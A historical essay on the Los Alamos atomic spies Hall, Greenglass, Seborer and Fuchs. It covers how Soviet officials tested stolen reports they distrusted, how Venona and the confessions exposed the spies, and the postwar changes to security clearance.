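Like Fuchs, Hall volunteered. In the autumn of 1944 he went home on leave and looked for someone in Soviet intelligence. This was difficult because, as Haynes points out, he couldn't just walk into an embassy and ask for the intelligence officer. According to a Soviet cable of 12 November, which American codebreakers later read, he had handed over an account of the laboratory and named its most important people. The Soviets gave him the code name MLAD, "youngster", which Wellerstein thinks revealed a little too much about his identity.

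Hall's college roommate, also a Communist, made the first courier trip to New Mexico, and Lona Cohen, an American, took over later. She was presumably the courier in a story that the writer Richard Rhodes told Bethe in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1993)*. In the spring of 1945, a woman about to board a train in Albuquerque saw security men checking luggage. She put her documents in a box of tissues, asked one of the men to hold it while she found her ticket, then took it back and boarded. The story came from a Russian with a KGB past, so it may be embellished. The Russian credited the documents to an unknown physicist called Perseus. Nobody outside the intelligence services had heard of Hall's spying in 1993, and OSTI notes that before his name came out, people sometimes mistook Perseus for the source who turned out to be Hall.

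Hall passed on information about implosion and other aspects of weapon design. He supplied less than Fuchs did, and in less detail, but OSTI considers his information an important supplement to Fuchs's material and a confirmation of it.

Hall's motive is harder to establish than Fuchs's. Fuchs explained himself within a year of his last meeting with a Soviet contact, but Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in the early 1950s, and most of what is known about his reasons comes from what he said in his seventies. By then he said he had spied to preserve a balance of power. Wellerstein is suspicious of this explanation, partly because it was much easier to give in 1997 than in 1944, and partly because of his own experience with nineteen-year-olds. He places Hall's motives somewhere between ideology and ego, and thinks ego may have played a large part. Hall seems to have recognised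 that he had been brash and arrogant, though he still thought his younger self had been right.

There is better evidence that Hall was a Communist when he volunteered than that he was reasoning about the balance of power. He may well have had such thoughts in 1944, but when he explained his decision in the 1990s, he had lived through the whole Cold War and already knew the consequences.

### David Greenglass

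Greenglass was a machinist, not a scientist, and he did not volunteer at first. He grew up on the Lower East Side of New York, studied at two technical colleges, and worked in his trade until the Army drafted him and assigned him to a detachment of technically trained soldiers. It sent him briefly to Oak Ridge and then, in the summer of 1944, to Los Alamos, where he machined equipment for the non-nuclear parts of the implosion bomb.

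Soviet intelligence reached David Greenglass through his family. His sister Ethel had married Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a large network of industrial spies in New York. Greenglass told his wife, Ruth, that he was on a big project in New Mexico, and she told the Rosenbergs. Julius had already heard about the atomic bomb from his Soviet contacts and guessed what the project was. He could not visit Greenglass himself, because Army counterintelligence knew he was a Communist and would have noticed him in Santa Fe. A soldier's wife could visit her husband without arousing the same suspicion, so the Rosenbergs recruited Ruth. She recruited David, who settled the arrangement with Julius while on leave in New York.

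Ruth later rented an apartment in Albuquerque, and the Army gave Greenglass weekend passes to visit her. Gold visited the apartment in 1945, on a trip to meet Fuchs. Haynes calls this a terrible mistake by the KGB, because one courier now knew two spies at the same laboratory, and investigators later followed that link.

According to the Joint Committee's summary of his testimony, Greenglass gave Gold sketches and written descriptions of his work. He testified that he also supplied a list of scientists at Los Alamos, a list of people there who might be willing to spy, and a diagram of the bomb with an explanation.

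No machinist had to know how the whole bomb worked, so Greenglass's diagram needs explaining. He could not attend the colloquium, but he eventually became foreman of a shop that made weapon apparatus, and the scientists had to show the shop what they wanted. He also learned something from the parts themselves. Rhodes suggested to Bethe that Greenglass had very little sense of physics but had handled the objects and extrapolated from them. Compartmentalization works less well when a machinist can compare parts and think about what they are for.

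Knowledge of this kind is patchy. Rhodes found a detail in Greenglass's testimony that did not match the version in Fuchs's papers, and wondered whether Greenglass had seen an earlier design or was confused. Neither Rhodes nor Bethe thought that the drawings the FBI made public would have helped the Russians much. Bethe called Greenglass's information "just subsidiary to Fuchs" and thought its value lay in confirming other reports. Greenglass also testified as part of a bargain that kept his wife out of prison, so he had a reason to make his testimony useful to the prosecution. The committee relied on that testimony when it wrote that he could learn things "far beyond the scope of his assigned duties". It was probably right about how much of the project he could see, but his access is little evidence of how well he understood what he saw.

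Greenglass explained his spying by saying, "I was young, stupid, and immature, but I was a good Communist," according to OSTI. After he left the Army in 1946, Soviet intelligence urged him to study at the University of Chicago so that he could return to atomic research. It offered to pay his tuition, but the university turned him down.

### Four spies and no ring

Oscar Seborer, the fourth known spy at Los Alamos, had studied electrical engineering and arrived there in December 1944. He worked on electrical equipment for the implosion bomb and on preparations for the Trinity test. Harvey Klehr and Haynes uncovered his spying in 2019, and in January 2020 the *New York Times* reported that he had probably known more than any of the other three. The laboratory's historians checked their archive and disagreed. *The fourth atomic spy* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2021) concludes that Seborer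 had only a limited view of the project and that Fuchs knew far more. It is still unclear what Seborer gave away. An informant led the FBI to him in 1955, but he had already moved to the Soviet Union, and he died in Moscow in 2015.

Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at Los Alamos at the same time, but according to OSTI none of them knew that the other two were spying. There was no spy ring inside the laboratory, though people often speak of one. Fuchs and Hall had each decided separately to approach the Soviets, while Greenglass was asked to spy and needed little persuasion. Only Gold, who did not work on the project, knew more than one of the sources.

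According to OSTI, most of the project's other spies also volunteered, and most were likewise motivated by ideology rather than money. The shared ideology explains how three people could do the same thing without consulting each other. It also made them hard to buy off or frighten away. Fuchs had already risked his life as a Communist student while the Nazis were coming to power, so a warning about the Official Secrets Act was unlikely to impress him. The Soviet Union was then an ally, which must have made the step easier, although all three knew they had to hide it.

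The separation between the sources helped the Soviets. Haynes points out that an intelligence service with a single source has to wonder whether he is exaggerating or has become a double agent. Moscow had a senior theorist, a junior physicist and a machinist, who described the same bomb from different positions and could not have coordinated their accounts.

### Disloyalty and sound work

There is good evidence that Fuchs's official work was sound, and some of the best dates from before anyone at Los Alamos knew he was a spy. In 1949 Ralph Carlisle Smith, who had managed the laboratory's wartime patents, summarized what each member of the British Mission had contributed. The Mission had only nineteen people at Los Alamos (Piccolo 2023, *Los Alamos and the British Mission*). Smith wrote that Peierls and Fuchs had provided two-thirds of the team that made implosion possible, presumably meaning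 two people out of three. *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?* traces the estimate to Smith and says he took great care to share credit fairly.

On 18 July 1949, Bethe wrote about various British scientists to the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project. He called Peierls the most effective group leader in the Theoretical Division. He judged that replacing Peierls would have crippled other work, and that the group's results had given the project confidence in the weapon. These remarks are about Peierls, but Fuchs was one of the group's main theorists, and the group could hardly have earned that praise if Fuchs's results had kept turning out wrong.

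In 1949 neither Smith nor Bethe knew of a spy in the project, so they had no reason to shade their accounts or to look for deliberate mistakes. Bethe had reason to look a few months later, once he learned that Fuchs had been a spy. He told the FBI that he had always considered Fuchs absolutely loyal and no longer knew whom he could ever trust, but he did not withdraw his opinion of Fuchs's work. He took pains to stress that Fuchs had worked very hard for the Americans, the British and the Russians. Wellerstein's reading of the files is that the FBI thought he overdid it.

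Bethe was not a neutral witness, since he had co-authored reports with Fuchs, but he was better placed than almost anyone to know whether the physics was right. Other people gave similar testimony. Edward Corson, who had worked with Fuchs in New York, first offered to help him after his arrest, then decided that Fuchs was a criminal who had done more than anyone to destroy faith in scientists. Corson did not think Fuchs especially brilliant, but he told the FBI that Fuchs had worked hard and diligently on every problem he was given. MI5 did not consider Corson very reliable, and on most subjects he wasn't, but by then he had no wish to flatter Fuchs.

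Other people's continued use of the work may be stronger evidence than any of these opinions. A report that is still a classic after eighty years has had many readers who could have found a planted error. The Los Alamos National Laboratory says Fuchs knew so much about the implosion bomb because he played a large part in developing it. On this account, the same work made him useful to Los Alamos and enabled him to damage it.

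The evidence for the others is thinner. Seborer's managers competed for him. Kenneth Bainbridge, the director of the Trinity test, asked to have him back because he was "extremely valuable", and the Army promoted him twice in about six months. Greenglass rose to foreman, which suggests that nobody was complaining about the parts he made. Hall's professors had vouched for his ability, but they did so before he arrived, so their recommendation doesn't show how he behaved there.

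A spy has practical reasons to work well, the first of which is access. Los Alamos was short of good theorists, so those who solved problems were told about more of them. Fuchs's colleagues gave him the information he needed because they wanted his help, so he did not have to break into anything or ask suspicious questions. If his work had been poor, they would have consulted him less and perhaps scrutinized his calculations.

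The second reason is that Fuchs needed true information to pass on. When he gave Gold one of his own reports, an error in it would have misled Moscow as well as Oak Ridge. He could have kept a correct version for the Soviets and a false one for his colleagues, but he would have had to do the work twice and keep the two versions straight while others in his group built on his numbers. He may have had a third reason until the spring of 1945, because he had fled the Nazis and the project's original purpose was to get the bomb before they did.

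These reasons hold only while the job gives the spy a chance to learn something useful. Bethe told Rhodes about Alfred Sarant, an engineer who came to Cornell University after the war and worked as a technician in the nuclear laboratory there. His work was perfectly reasonable at first. Then, as Bethe saw it, Sarant realised that he could not find out anything from him, lost interest and stopped working, and the laboratory's director fired him. Sarant disappeared in 1950, when the FBI was rounding up Rosenberg's associates, and later turned up as the head of a design bureau in Leningrad. Bethe was recalling this more than forty years later and guessing at Sarant's motives, and Sarant may have stopped working for some other reason. But if Bethe was right, Sarant had worked well in order to get information, and stopped when he saw that he would not get it.

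None of this evidence can settle whether Fuchs held anything back. Smith, Bethe and the later readers of his reports could judge the work he had done but had no way to know how much more he could have done. If he saw a quicker way through a problem and kept quiet, there would be no report to check and no wrong number for a colleague to find. A reputation for diligence would have helped him hide this, since people rarely ask whether someone who works hard could be doing more.

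Fuchs's manner would not have revealed his spying either. Benedict dealt with him in New York in 1943 and 1944, when Fuchs was spying, and met him again at Harwell in September 1949, some months after Fuchs had stopped. Benedict found him the same "dreamy, abstract" man as before.

The FBI's interviews with Fuchs's colleagues dealt mostly with his friends, his politics and what he could have known, and much less with whether he had worked as well as he could for the laboratory. His confession is of limited help, because Haynes finds that he played down some of what he had done, especially in Britain. He said that he had loved the work at Harwell and that his leaving would seriously harm it. He admitted to holding back only from the Soviet Union, when he began to sift the information he gave them. He told Skardon that it was difficult to say exactly when and how he had done this, because it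 "went up and down with my inner struggles".

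## How the Soviet project used reports it did not trust, 1941 to 1949

Soviet officials worried about the honesty of their sources long before Fuchs began to sift what he gave them. They were integrators too, since they had to decide what to build from the work of people in foreign laboratories whom they couldn't supervise. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, made many of these decisions, and in 1945 Stalin put him in charge of the crash programme to build a bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lavrentiy P. Beria*, he distrusted the scientists on his project and was particularly suspicious of Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed its research.

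### The fear of a lure

In October 1941 Moscow received a secret British report from John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London. The MAUD committee, six physicists whom the British government had asked to study whether an atomic bomb could be built, had written the report that summer and concluded that it was possible and would take two or three years. The historian David Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Moscow did nothing with the report because the German army was advancing on the city and because Beria thought that the information from Cairncross and his fellow agents was too good and might be a trap.

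Cook's *Radioactive Leak* says Beria suspected that the British and Americans wanted to lead the Soviet Union into a costly scientific dead end. Stalin shared this suspicion. Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) says Stalin dismissed the first reports as disinformation meant to draw scarce resources away from the war. The fear was reasonable, because even reports with no wrong numbers could have persuaded the Soviet Union to commit its physicists and factories to a weapon that would never work or would come too late to matter.

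Evidence from sources other than the British agents helped wear down this suspicion. Reports of German work reached Moscow separately. Georgi Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from American, British and German journals, and wrote to Stalin about it in 1942. Leonid Kvasnikov, an intelligence officer, had noticed this too. The gap in publication would have been hard to fake, because someone would have had to persuade physicists on both sides of the war to stop publishing.

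In September 1942 Stalin ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible. The initial commitment was small, and in April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory still had only 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. Kurchatov pleaded with Beria for more support and pointed to "the colossal development of this work abroad". The war explains most of the shortage, but keeping the programme small also limited what the Soviets could lose if the intelligence was a deception. Cook reports that even after the work had started, Beria told the scientists that if the material turned out to be a deception, "down you all go into the cellars".

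The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed everyone that an atomic bomb could work. Two weeks later Stalin made the project a national priority. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

### Kurchatov and the restricted reports

Kurchatov first saw the intelligence in the autumn of 1942. He judged that very good physicists had written the MAUD report and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. He could compare the report with a Soviet estimate of how much material a bomb would need, which the physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated before the German invasion interrupted their work. But the Soviet and British calculations were not entirely independent. Holloway points out that both started from a published article by Rudolf Peierls, so a mistake in it could have misled both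 countries.

Kurchatov also had doubts about the later material. He wondered whether the reports reflected "the real course of research" and feared that they might be a fabrication meant to mislead Soviet science. Shamberg quotes this account from Khariton, who became the chief designer of the first Soviet bomb, and Yuri Smirnov, a younger weapons physicist.

Kurchatov received all the intelligence himself and needed special permission to show parts of it to Khariton and a few others. He could not tell the rest of his colleagues where his ideas came from. Some believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and he got a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition. Most of his colleagues learned only around 1990 that they had been following an American design.

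The restrictions were there to protect the sources, but they also gave Kurchatov a kind of blind test. A physicist who has seen a report may simply find reasons to agree with it, so a match means more when he has worked out his own answer without seeing the report. The test was only partly blind, because Kurchatov and Khariton set the tasks and could steer people towards the American solution. It also created extra work. In Holloway's words, "they had to redo everything", because nobody could settle a question by citing the intelligence.

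### What agreement between spies could prove

Moscow could also compare its sources with each other, since Fuchs and Hall had not coordinated their accounts of the plutonium bomb. Two people working separately would be very unlikely to invent the same false account, so their agreement was good evidence that neither had made the material up. It also gave some protection against slips of memory and copying errors.

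Agreement between the two men's reports was weaker evidence against a deception by the Americans. If Groves's officers had known about both men and shown them the same doctored documents, their reports would have matched. The officers in fact knew about neither man, but Moscow could not be certain of that.

Agreement between Fuchs and Hall also could not show that Los Alamos was right, because both relied on the same laboratory's measurements and theories. If the laboratory had measured something wrongly, both would have reported the same wrong number. This would have been a shared failure, in which several parts or checkers go wrong together from a common cause, as separately written computer programs sometimes do. A third spy at Los Alamos would not have helped much, because Moscow needed evidence from outside the laboratory, such as Soviet experiments.

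In the summer of 1945, Soviet intelligence drew on several agents to tell Beria that the Americans would test a plutonium device on about 10 July and expected an explosion equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July, and the explosion was several times as large. The agents may well have accurately reported what people at Los Alamos expected, but those people had guessed too low.

Fuchs's information about the hydrogen bomb is a more serious example. In 1948 he gave the Soviet Union an account of American ideas from two years earlier. Zeldovich's group received it, but a second group, which included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov, did not. According to Holloway, there is no sign that intelligence contributed to the design Sakharov proposed, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in 1953. Zeldovich's group had been pursuing a design similar to the American one, and the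 project abandoned that design as hopeless in 1954. Fuchs seems to have described the American idea truthfully, so the failure did not come from deception.

The explosions at Trinity and Nagasaki showed that the Los Alamos design for the plutonium bomb worked as a whole. Kurchatov and Khariton still had to find out whether the papers they had received described that bomb correctly.

### Questioning Niels Bohr

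In November 1945 Beria had Niels Bohr questioned. Bohr had returned to Copenhagen after spending the end of the war at Los Alamos, and he was known to favour the free exchange of scientific knowledge. *What Bohr told Beria* (Wellerstein, 2012) translates Beria's letter to Stalin about the operation. Beria sent an intelligence colonel, a translator and the physicist Yakov Terletsky, who pretended to be looking for scientific equipment that the Germans had taken. Terletsky met Bohr on 14 and 16 November and asked him 22 questions that Kurchatov and other scientists had prepared. Beria's stated aim was to get information, but Bohr's answers could also have been used to check what Moscow already had.

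Terletsky was a statistical physicist who knew almost nothing about nuclear physics and had spent less than a week learning the basics. Beria chose a novice because an expert's questions might have shown Bohr how much the Soviet Union knew. But a novice would also struggle to notice a weak answer and press Bohr on it.

Bohr gave away very little. When asked for a basic physical constant, he said only that it was more than two and claimed that the exact value did not matter. Wellerstein has no doubt that Bohr knew the value and that it mattered. Bohr also said he did not know what material the bombs dropped on Japan had contained, which Wellerstein is fairly sure was a lie. Bohr talked much more freely when Terletsky asked about defences against the bomb, and argued at length that international control was the only defence.

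Bohr's technical answers hardly went beyond the Smyth Report, the official account of the Manhattan Project that the American government had published in August. Kurchatov still evaluated them favourably, writing that Bohr had given a definite answer about how the Americans produced uranium-235, which had satisfied the specialist who wanted to know. That answer would have been useful to someone who suspected that the Smyth Report was false. But if Bohr was deliberately keeping to what the Americans had published, his agreement with the report did not show that it was true.

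Wellerstein suspects that Kurchatov wrote so warmly to keep Beria pleased with everyone who had taken part. If so, Beria was getting an unreliable report about his attempt to check other reports. Anyone who governs by fear has this problem because the people who evaluate evidence for him also have to think about what he wants to hear.

### Repetition and the test of August 1949

Soviet scientists received the detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in the second half of 1945. Shamberg quotes Khariton and Smirnov as saying that specialists at Arzamas-16, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, had to do a large amount of experimental work and calculation to establish that it was authentic. The research laboratories there began work only in the spring of 1947, so much of the checking came long after the description arrived.

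Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. Shamberg adds that Stalin and his aides did not believe their own scientists could produce an original design. By this time the leaders had more confidence in the stolen design than in the physicists checking it, because the American bomb had exploded and their own scientists had so far offered only calculations.

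Beria could not follow the checking himself. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, who sat on the committee that ran the project, complained to Stalin in November 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. Kapitsa offered to teach him physics, but the lessons never happened, and Kapitsa soon left the committee.

When Kurchatov's first experimental reactor started up in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was running. At another plant he asked Anatoly Alexandrov, the physicist in charge, how he could know that a piece of metal was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel that it was warm. Beria answered that somebody could have heated it. Alexandrov then invited him to stay all night and see that it did not cool down, which was a sound test that required no physics, but Beria walked off.

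On 29 August 1949 the project exploded its first bomb at a test site in Kazakhstan. Unlike the interview with Bohr, the test did not depend on anyone's honesty. If Fuchs had lied about something essential, or if Khariton's people had made a serious mistake in checking his reports, the bomb would probably have failed. But Beria could not have known from the failure alone which of them was to blame, and he would already have spent the money. The scientists had earlier repeated the reported work piece by piece, which gave them a chance to find a false report before they built everything else around it.

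Even the explosion did not quite satisfy Beria. He had stationed Mikhail Meshcheryakov, who had watched American tests in the Pacific in 1946, at an observation post. After the explosion, Beria asked him whether it had looked like the American ones, by telephone in Shamberg's account and in person in Holloway's. Holloway remarks, "You don't ask that if you trust your scientists." According to Shamberg, Beria reported the success to Stalin only after Meshcheryakov had reassured him.

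### How much time the spies saved

In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs, Greenglass and two physicists who had worked in Canada, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. It reasoned that the Soviet Union could avoid many of the mistakes and false leads that had delayed the Americans. For example, the United States had built three plants to separate uranium by different methods, and Fuchs knew about the one that proved best. The committee also thought that the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945.

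This comparison leaves out the extra work that distrust required. Americans who received their own results from the future would have had little reason to repeat them, while Kurchatov had to allow for the possibility that the reports were fabricated. The committee's example of the uranium plants also has little bearing on the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium. The Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. And the committee could not include Hall in its assessment, because it did not know about him.

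Later estimates are similar. The Department of Energy puts the gain at 12 to 18 months or more, and FAS mentions estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies together. Shamberg cites publications that credit the American design alone with saving a year.

In Russia the argument was about credit as well as time. After the Soviet Union collapsed, former intelligence officers claimed that they, not the physicists, were the true fathers of the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected this in *The Khariton version*. Khariton had already admitted in 1992 that the first bomb was a copy of the American one, but he and Smirnov argued that stolen papers are useless without scientists who can understand them and an industry that can make the materials.

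The scientists were defending their own life's work, but Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled technical intelligence in London during the war, partly agreed with them. According to *Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish, 1996), he said at a 1996 reunion of the Soviet nuclear programme that spying had saved time but had not been the most important factor. He explained that practical know-how was much harder to steal than designs. The chemists who purified the plutonium found this out when their process worked far less well than its inventors had predicted, and they had to redevelop it from scratch.

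Reed and Kramish also compare the two countries' schedules. The Soviet Union took 32 months from its first chain reaction to its first test, and the United States had taken 31. Espionage may still have saved time, because the Soviet Union was rebuilding after a devastating war and might otherwise have taken much longer. But the similar schedules suggest that the time needed to produce plutonium determined much of the pace. The Soviet Union had enough plutonium for a bomb only at the end of June 1949, two months before the test, so a design finished a year earlier would have had to wait. Uranium that Soviet teams found in Germany in 1945 may have saved about a year by itself, as much as some estimates of the time saved by the stolen design.

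Wellerstein doubts that anyone can reliably estimate how much time espionage saved, because Soviet scientists redid all the work independently. His objection seems right. A historian would have to know how long the same scientists would have taken without the reports, and they never worked without them. Espionage probably saved some time, and a year or so is plausible, but the estimates are informed guesses.

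The Soviet project could repeat the work and still save time, because confirming an answer usually takes less time than finding it. Suppose a team would need 24 months to find a design by itself, much of it spent on ideas that fail, and 12 months to repeat all the work behind a correct design it has been given. If it repeats everything, it saves 12 months. If it repeats only half, it saves 18, but any lie or mistake in the other half goes into the product. If it checks nothing, it saves 24 months but depends completely on its source.

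The Soviet leaders also could not learn through repetition whether there was a better design than the one they were copying. Their own scientists had one in mind, but slowed their work on it to finish the American version. In 1949 the scientists reported that calculations and experiments had shown their design to be superior, and the Soviet Union tested it successfully in 1951.

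## How the spies were found and how security changed, 1945 to 1954

Western governments found out about the theft slowly, while Soviet physicists were checking the stolen design. They first learned of it from Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, who defected in September 1945 and gave the Canadian authorities papers that exposed a large spy ring. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the only member of the ring who had given away atomic secrets was Allan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada. In February 1945 he had passed on what he knew. He confessed a year later and received a ten-year sentence.

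Gouzenko's papers did not lead to anyone at Los Alamos, but after May's conviction MI5 looked again at physicists who were foreign-born or on the far left. Late in 1946 Henry Arnold, the security officer at Harwell, told MI5 that he was uneasy about Fuchs, and MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947. Kassimeris and Price explain that it found nothing because Fuchs had temporarily stopped meeting the Soviets.

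Another hint came that winter from Bernard Baruch, who had led the American delegation in the United Nations talks on controlling atomic energy. In February 1947 the *New York Times* reported that he had told Congress that Soviet delegates used phrases and asked questions that could have come only from secret material. This was a sensible way to look for a leak, since people who receive secrets may reveal them in conversation, but it gave no clue to who had passed them on.

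### Venona

The evidence against Fuchs came from wartime Soviet intelligence telegrams that an American programme, Venona, had partly decoded. Army codebreakers started Venona on 1 February 1943 at Arlington Hall in Virginia, according to *Venona Story* (2019), a history by their successor, the National Security Agency. The codebreakers had thousands of telegrams between Moscow and its missions abroad, and did not know at first that many were about spying.

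Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers with a codebook, then disguised the numbers by adding others from a page of random digits. Nobody can break such a cipher if each page is used only once, but the Soviet service had issued some pages twice. Even so, the work took years. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read part of a two-year-old message that listed the leading scientists of the Manhattan Project.

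The Army cautiously told the FBI about the messages in 1947, and from October 1948 FBI agent Robert Lamphere worked closely with Gardner. The Army did not allow the FBI to make the messages public or ever use them as evidence in court. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, calls the messages "starter kits" for investigations that had to produce other evidence.

Most agents appeared in the cables only under cover names. One of them, REST, had belonged to the British contingent in America, and according to MI5's account of the case, investigators narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls. MI5 began intercepting Fuchs's letters and telephone calls in July 1949. On 29 August, the day the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission sent the FBI a copy of a technical report by K. Fuchs. It matched a report that REST had handed over in June 1944.

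Older clues now made sense. The FBI told the British that Fuchs's name appeared in a notebook belonging to Israel Halperin, a Canadian mathematician caught up in the Gouzenko affair, and in a captured German document listing Communists and Soviet agents. Neither clue had led anyone to Fuchs.

The cables could also lead investigators to the wrong man. Peierls was innocent, but he fitted the description of REST well enough to be one of two remaining suspects. The FBI made a similar mistake when it was looking for ANTENNA, who was Julius Rosenberg. An early version of one message seemed to describe ANTENNA as a Communist of about 25 who lived in New York, had studied at Cooper Union and had worked for the Army Signal Corps at Fort Monmouth. Another message gave his wife's name as Ethel. For a while the FBI suspected a man named Joseph Weichbrod, who matched on nearly every point.

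The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold* takes this story from an internal FBI memo of 1956. In the final version of the message, the Soviet officer in New York asked permission to recruit Alfred Sarant, the engineer whom Bethe later knew at Cornell. Some of the details that pointed to Weichbrod were presumably about Sarant.

### Two confessions and an arrest

By September 1949 the FBI and MI5 were fairly sure that Fuchs was REST, but they had nothing they could show a court. The interception of his mail and calls began several months after his last meeting with his Soviet contact, and it produced no evidence. MI5 decided to press him to confess and gave the job to William Skardon, a former police officer.

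Fuchs's father had accepted a post at the University of Leipzig, in communist East Germany, and Fuchs had told the Harwell authorities about it himself. This gave Skardon an excuse to meet him and talk about his private life. In December Skardon told Fuchs that MI5 knew about his spying, which Fuchs denied. A month later Fuchs confessed to Skardon, saying his conscience had made him do it, though he seems to have first told Erna Skinner, the wife of his superior at Harwell.

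The police arrested Fuchs on 2 February 1950. On 1 March he pleaded guilty to four charges under the Official Secrets Act, and the judge sentenced him to fourteen years, the maximum. The trial lasted an hour and a half. If Fuchs had kept denying everything, the British could have moved him out of secret work, but it is hard to see what they could have charged him with.

The FBI wanted to question Fuchs at once about his American courier. British officials refused for more than two months, first because he was awaiting trial and then because he still had time to appeal. Sir Percy Sillitoe, the head of MI5, also argued that a new interrogator might destroy the confidence Skardon had built up. The FBI complained that the delay had seriously harmed its search for Fuchs's American contacts. Its agents questioned him between 20 May and 2 June, and he picked out Harry Gold from photographs.

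The agents also had other leads to Gold. The Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA, 1950), which had taken over the codebreaking, credited his identification to the cables, to Fuchs and to Fuchs's sister. The FBI arrested Gold in May, and he confessed. He had visited both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip in 1945, which gave the FBI its link between the two men. It arrested Greenglass in June because of what Gold said. Greenglass also confessed, and he named his own wife and Julius Rosenberg. The FBI arrested Rosenberg in July and Rosenberg's wife, Ethel, in August.

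On 22 August 1950 AFSA reported that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the ring. In the same memo AFSA named Hall, who was studying at the University of Chicago, and explained why the FBI couldn't arrest him.

### Why nobody charged Hall

Hall was in some ways the easiest spy in the cables to identify. Soviet officers normally gave a recruit's true name once and used a cover name from then on, so the codebreakers had to be lucky enough to recover the first message. They recovered Hall's, a telegram of 12 November 1944 that spelled out his name and that of Saville Sax, the college roommate who had advised him to hand over his report.

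AFSA noted that the government knew of Hall and Sax's activities only from the telegrams. By then the FBI had been investigating Hall for several months. In March 1951 agents in Chicago questioned him and Sax separately for three hours. Hall said he had never given anyone secret information and nobody had ever asked him to. The FBI stopped watching the two men closely in February 1952.

OSTI gives the usual explanation, that the government was unwilling to expose Venona in open court. There were legal obstacles too. Alan Belmont, the FBI's third-ranking official, warned in the 1956 memo that a defence lawyer would attack the messages as hearsay. He added that the messages were full of gaps, that the codebreakers had to make assumptions about meaning, and that later work might radically change a translation. So the government might have revealed Venona and still lost the case.

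The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* offers a different explanation. Hall's brother Edward was designing rocket engines for the Air Force, which promoted him soon after the FBI interviewed him about Theodore in June 1951. According to the article, the Air Force wanted to keep a valuable engineer, and the FBI understood this from the promotion and acted accordingly. The article also argues that the codebreaking had little secrecy left to protect, because William Weisband, a Soviet agent inside Arlington Hall, had already told Moscow about it.

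The article's point about Weisband is good, and protecting Venona from Moscow may have been a weaker reason than officials claimed. The rest of the article's argument is inferred from the timing of a promotion. In August 1950, more than four months before the FBI told the Air Force about the Hall brothers, AFSA had already written that Hall could not be arrested for lack of other evidence. The article also compares Hall with Rosenberg, whom the government convicted without producing the cables, but in that case prosecutors had Greenglass's testimony, and they had no witness against Hall.

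According to the same article, Hall told a colleague at Los Alamos in 1944 that he had met a Soviet agent. When the FBI asked the colleague about it in 1966, he said he knew nothing. The public first heard of Hall's spying when the NSA released the first translations in July 1995.

### Greenglass as a witness

Greenglass received fifteen years in prison under the bargain that protected his wife, Ruth. The Rosenbergs refused to cooperate, and the government executed them in June 1953. The cables support Greenglass's main claim, that Julius Rosenberg recruited him through Ruth.

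The decrypted Soviet messages give much less support to what David Greenglass said about his sister, Ethel Rosenberg. AFSA summarised a message of 27 November 1944 in which a Soviet officer described her as a party member and devoted wife who knew about her husband's work but, because of ill health, "did not engage in the work herself". According to OSTI's history, however, she knew of her husband's activities and "at times assisted him".

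Both statements could be true, since the cable describes one moment and Ethel might have helped earlier or later. But OSTI gives no example of her help. It also lists her cover name as WASP and Ruth Greenglass's as OSA. *Osa* is Russian for wasp, and AFSA attributed the name to Ruth, so OSTI seems to have treated the name and its translation as two cover names and given one to Ethel. The cable is better evidence, because the officer was writing privately to his superiors and had no obvious reason to play down what Ethel did.

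*The Brother*, a CIA review of Sam Roberts's book, recounts how the journalist tracked Greenglass down many years later and interviewed him. Greenglass admitted that he did not remember his sister typing his notes, though he had sworn at the trial that she did. He had told the truth about a good deal, including his own spying, which makes the rest of his evidence harder to judge.

### New rules for clearance

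The main American reform came before anyone caught Fuchs. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 ended the arrangement under which the FBI stayed out of the project. From January 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army, the FBI had to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of everyone who applied to work for the Commission and of contractors' staff who would see restricted data. People the Manhattan District had already cleared could keep their access while they waited for an investigation.

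The Commission still cleared British visitors without an FBI investigation. In October 1947 a British office in Washington asked it to clear Fuchs for a visit, and it did so within about two weeks. The FBI found no record of being asked even to check his name. In February 1950, three days after Fuchs's arrest, the FBI asked the Commission whether this was still the policy. The Commission's general manager replied that it accepted British and Canadian clearances "just as they accept ours". The FBI could not recall any case in which the Commission had asked it to investigate a British or Canadian scientist.

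So for three years Americans faced a much stricter check while the route Fuchs had used stayed open. In March 1950 the FBI suggested that foreign governments at least supply a written report on each person they cleared. That would have let the Americans judge the evidence behind an assurance, which Groves's officers had never asked to do.

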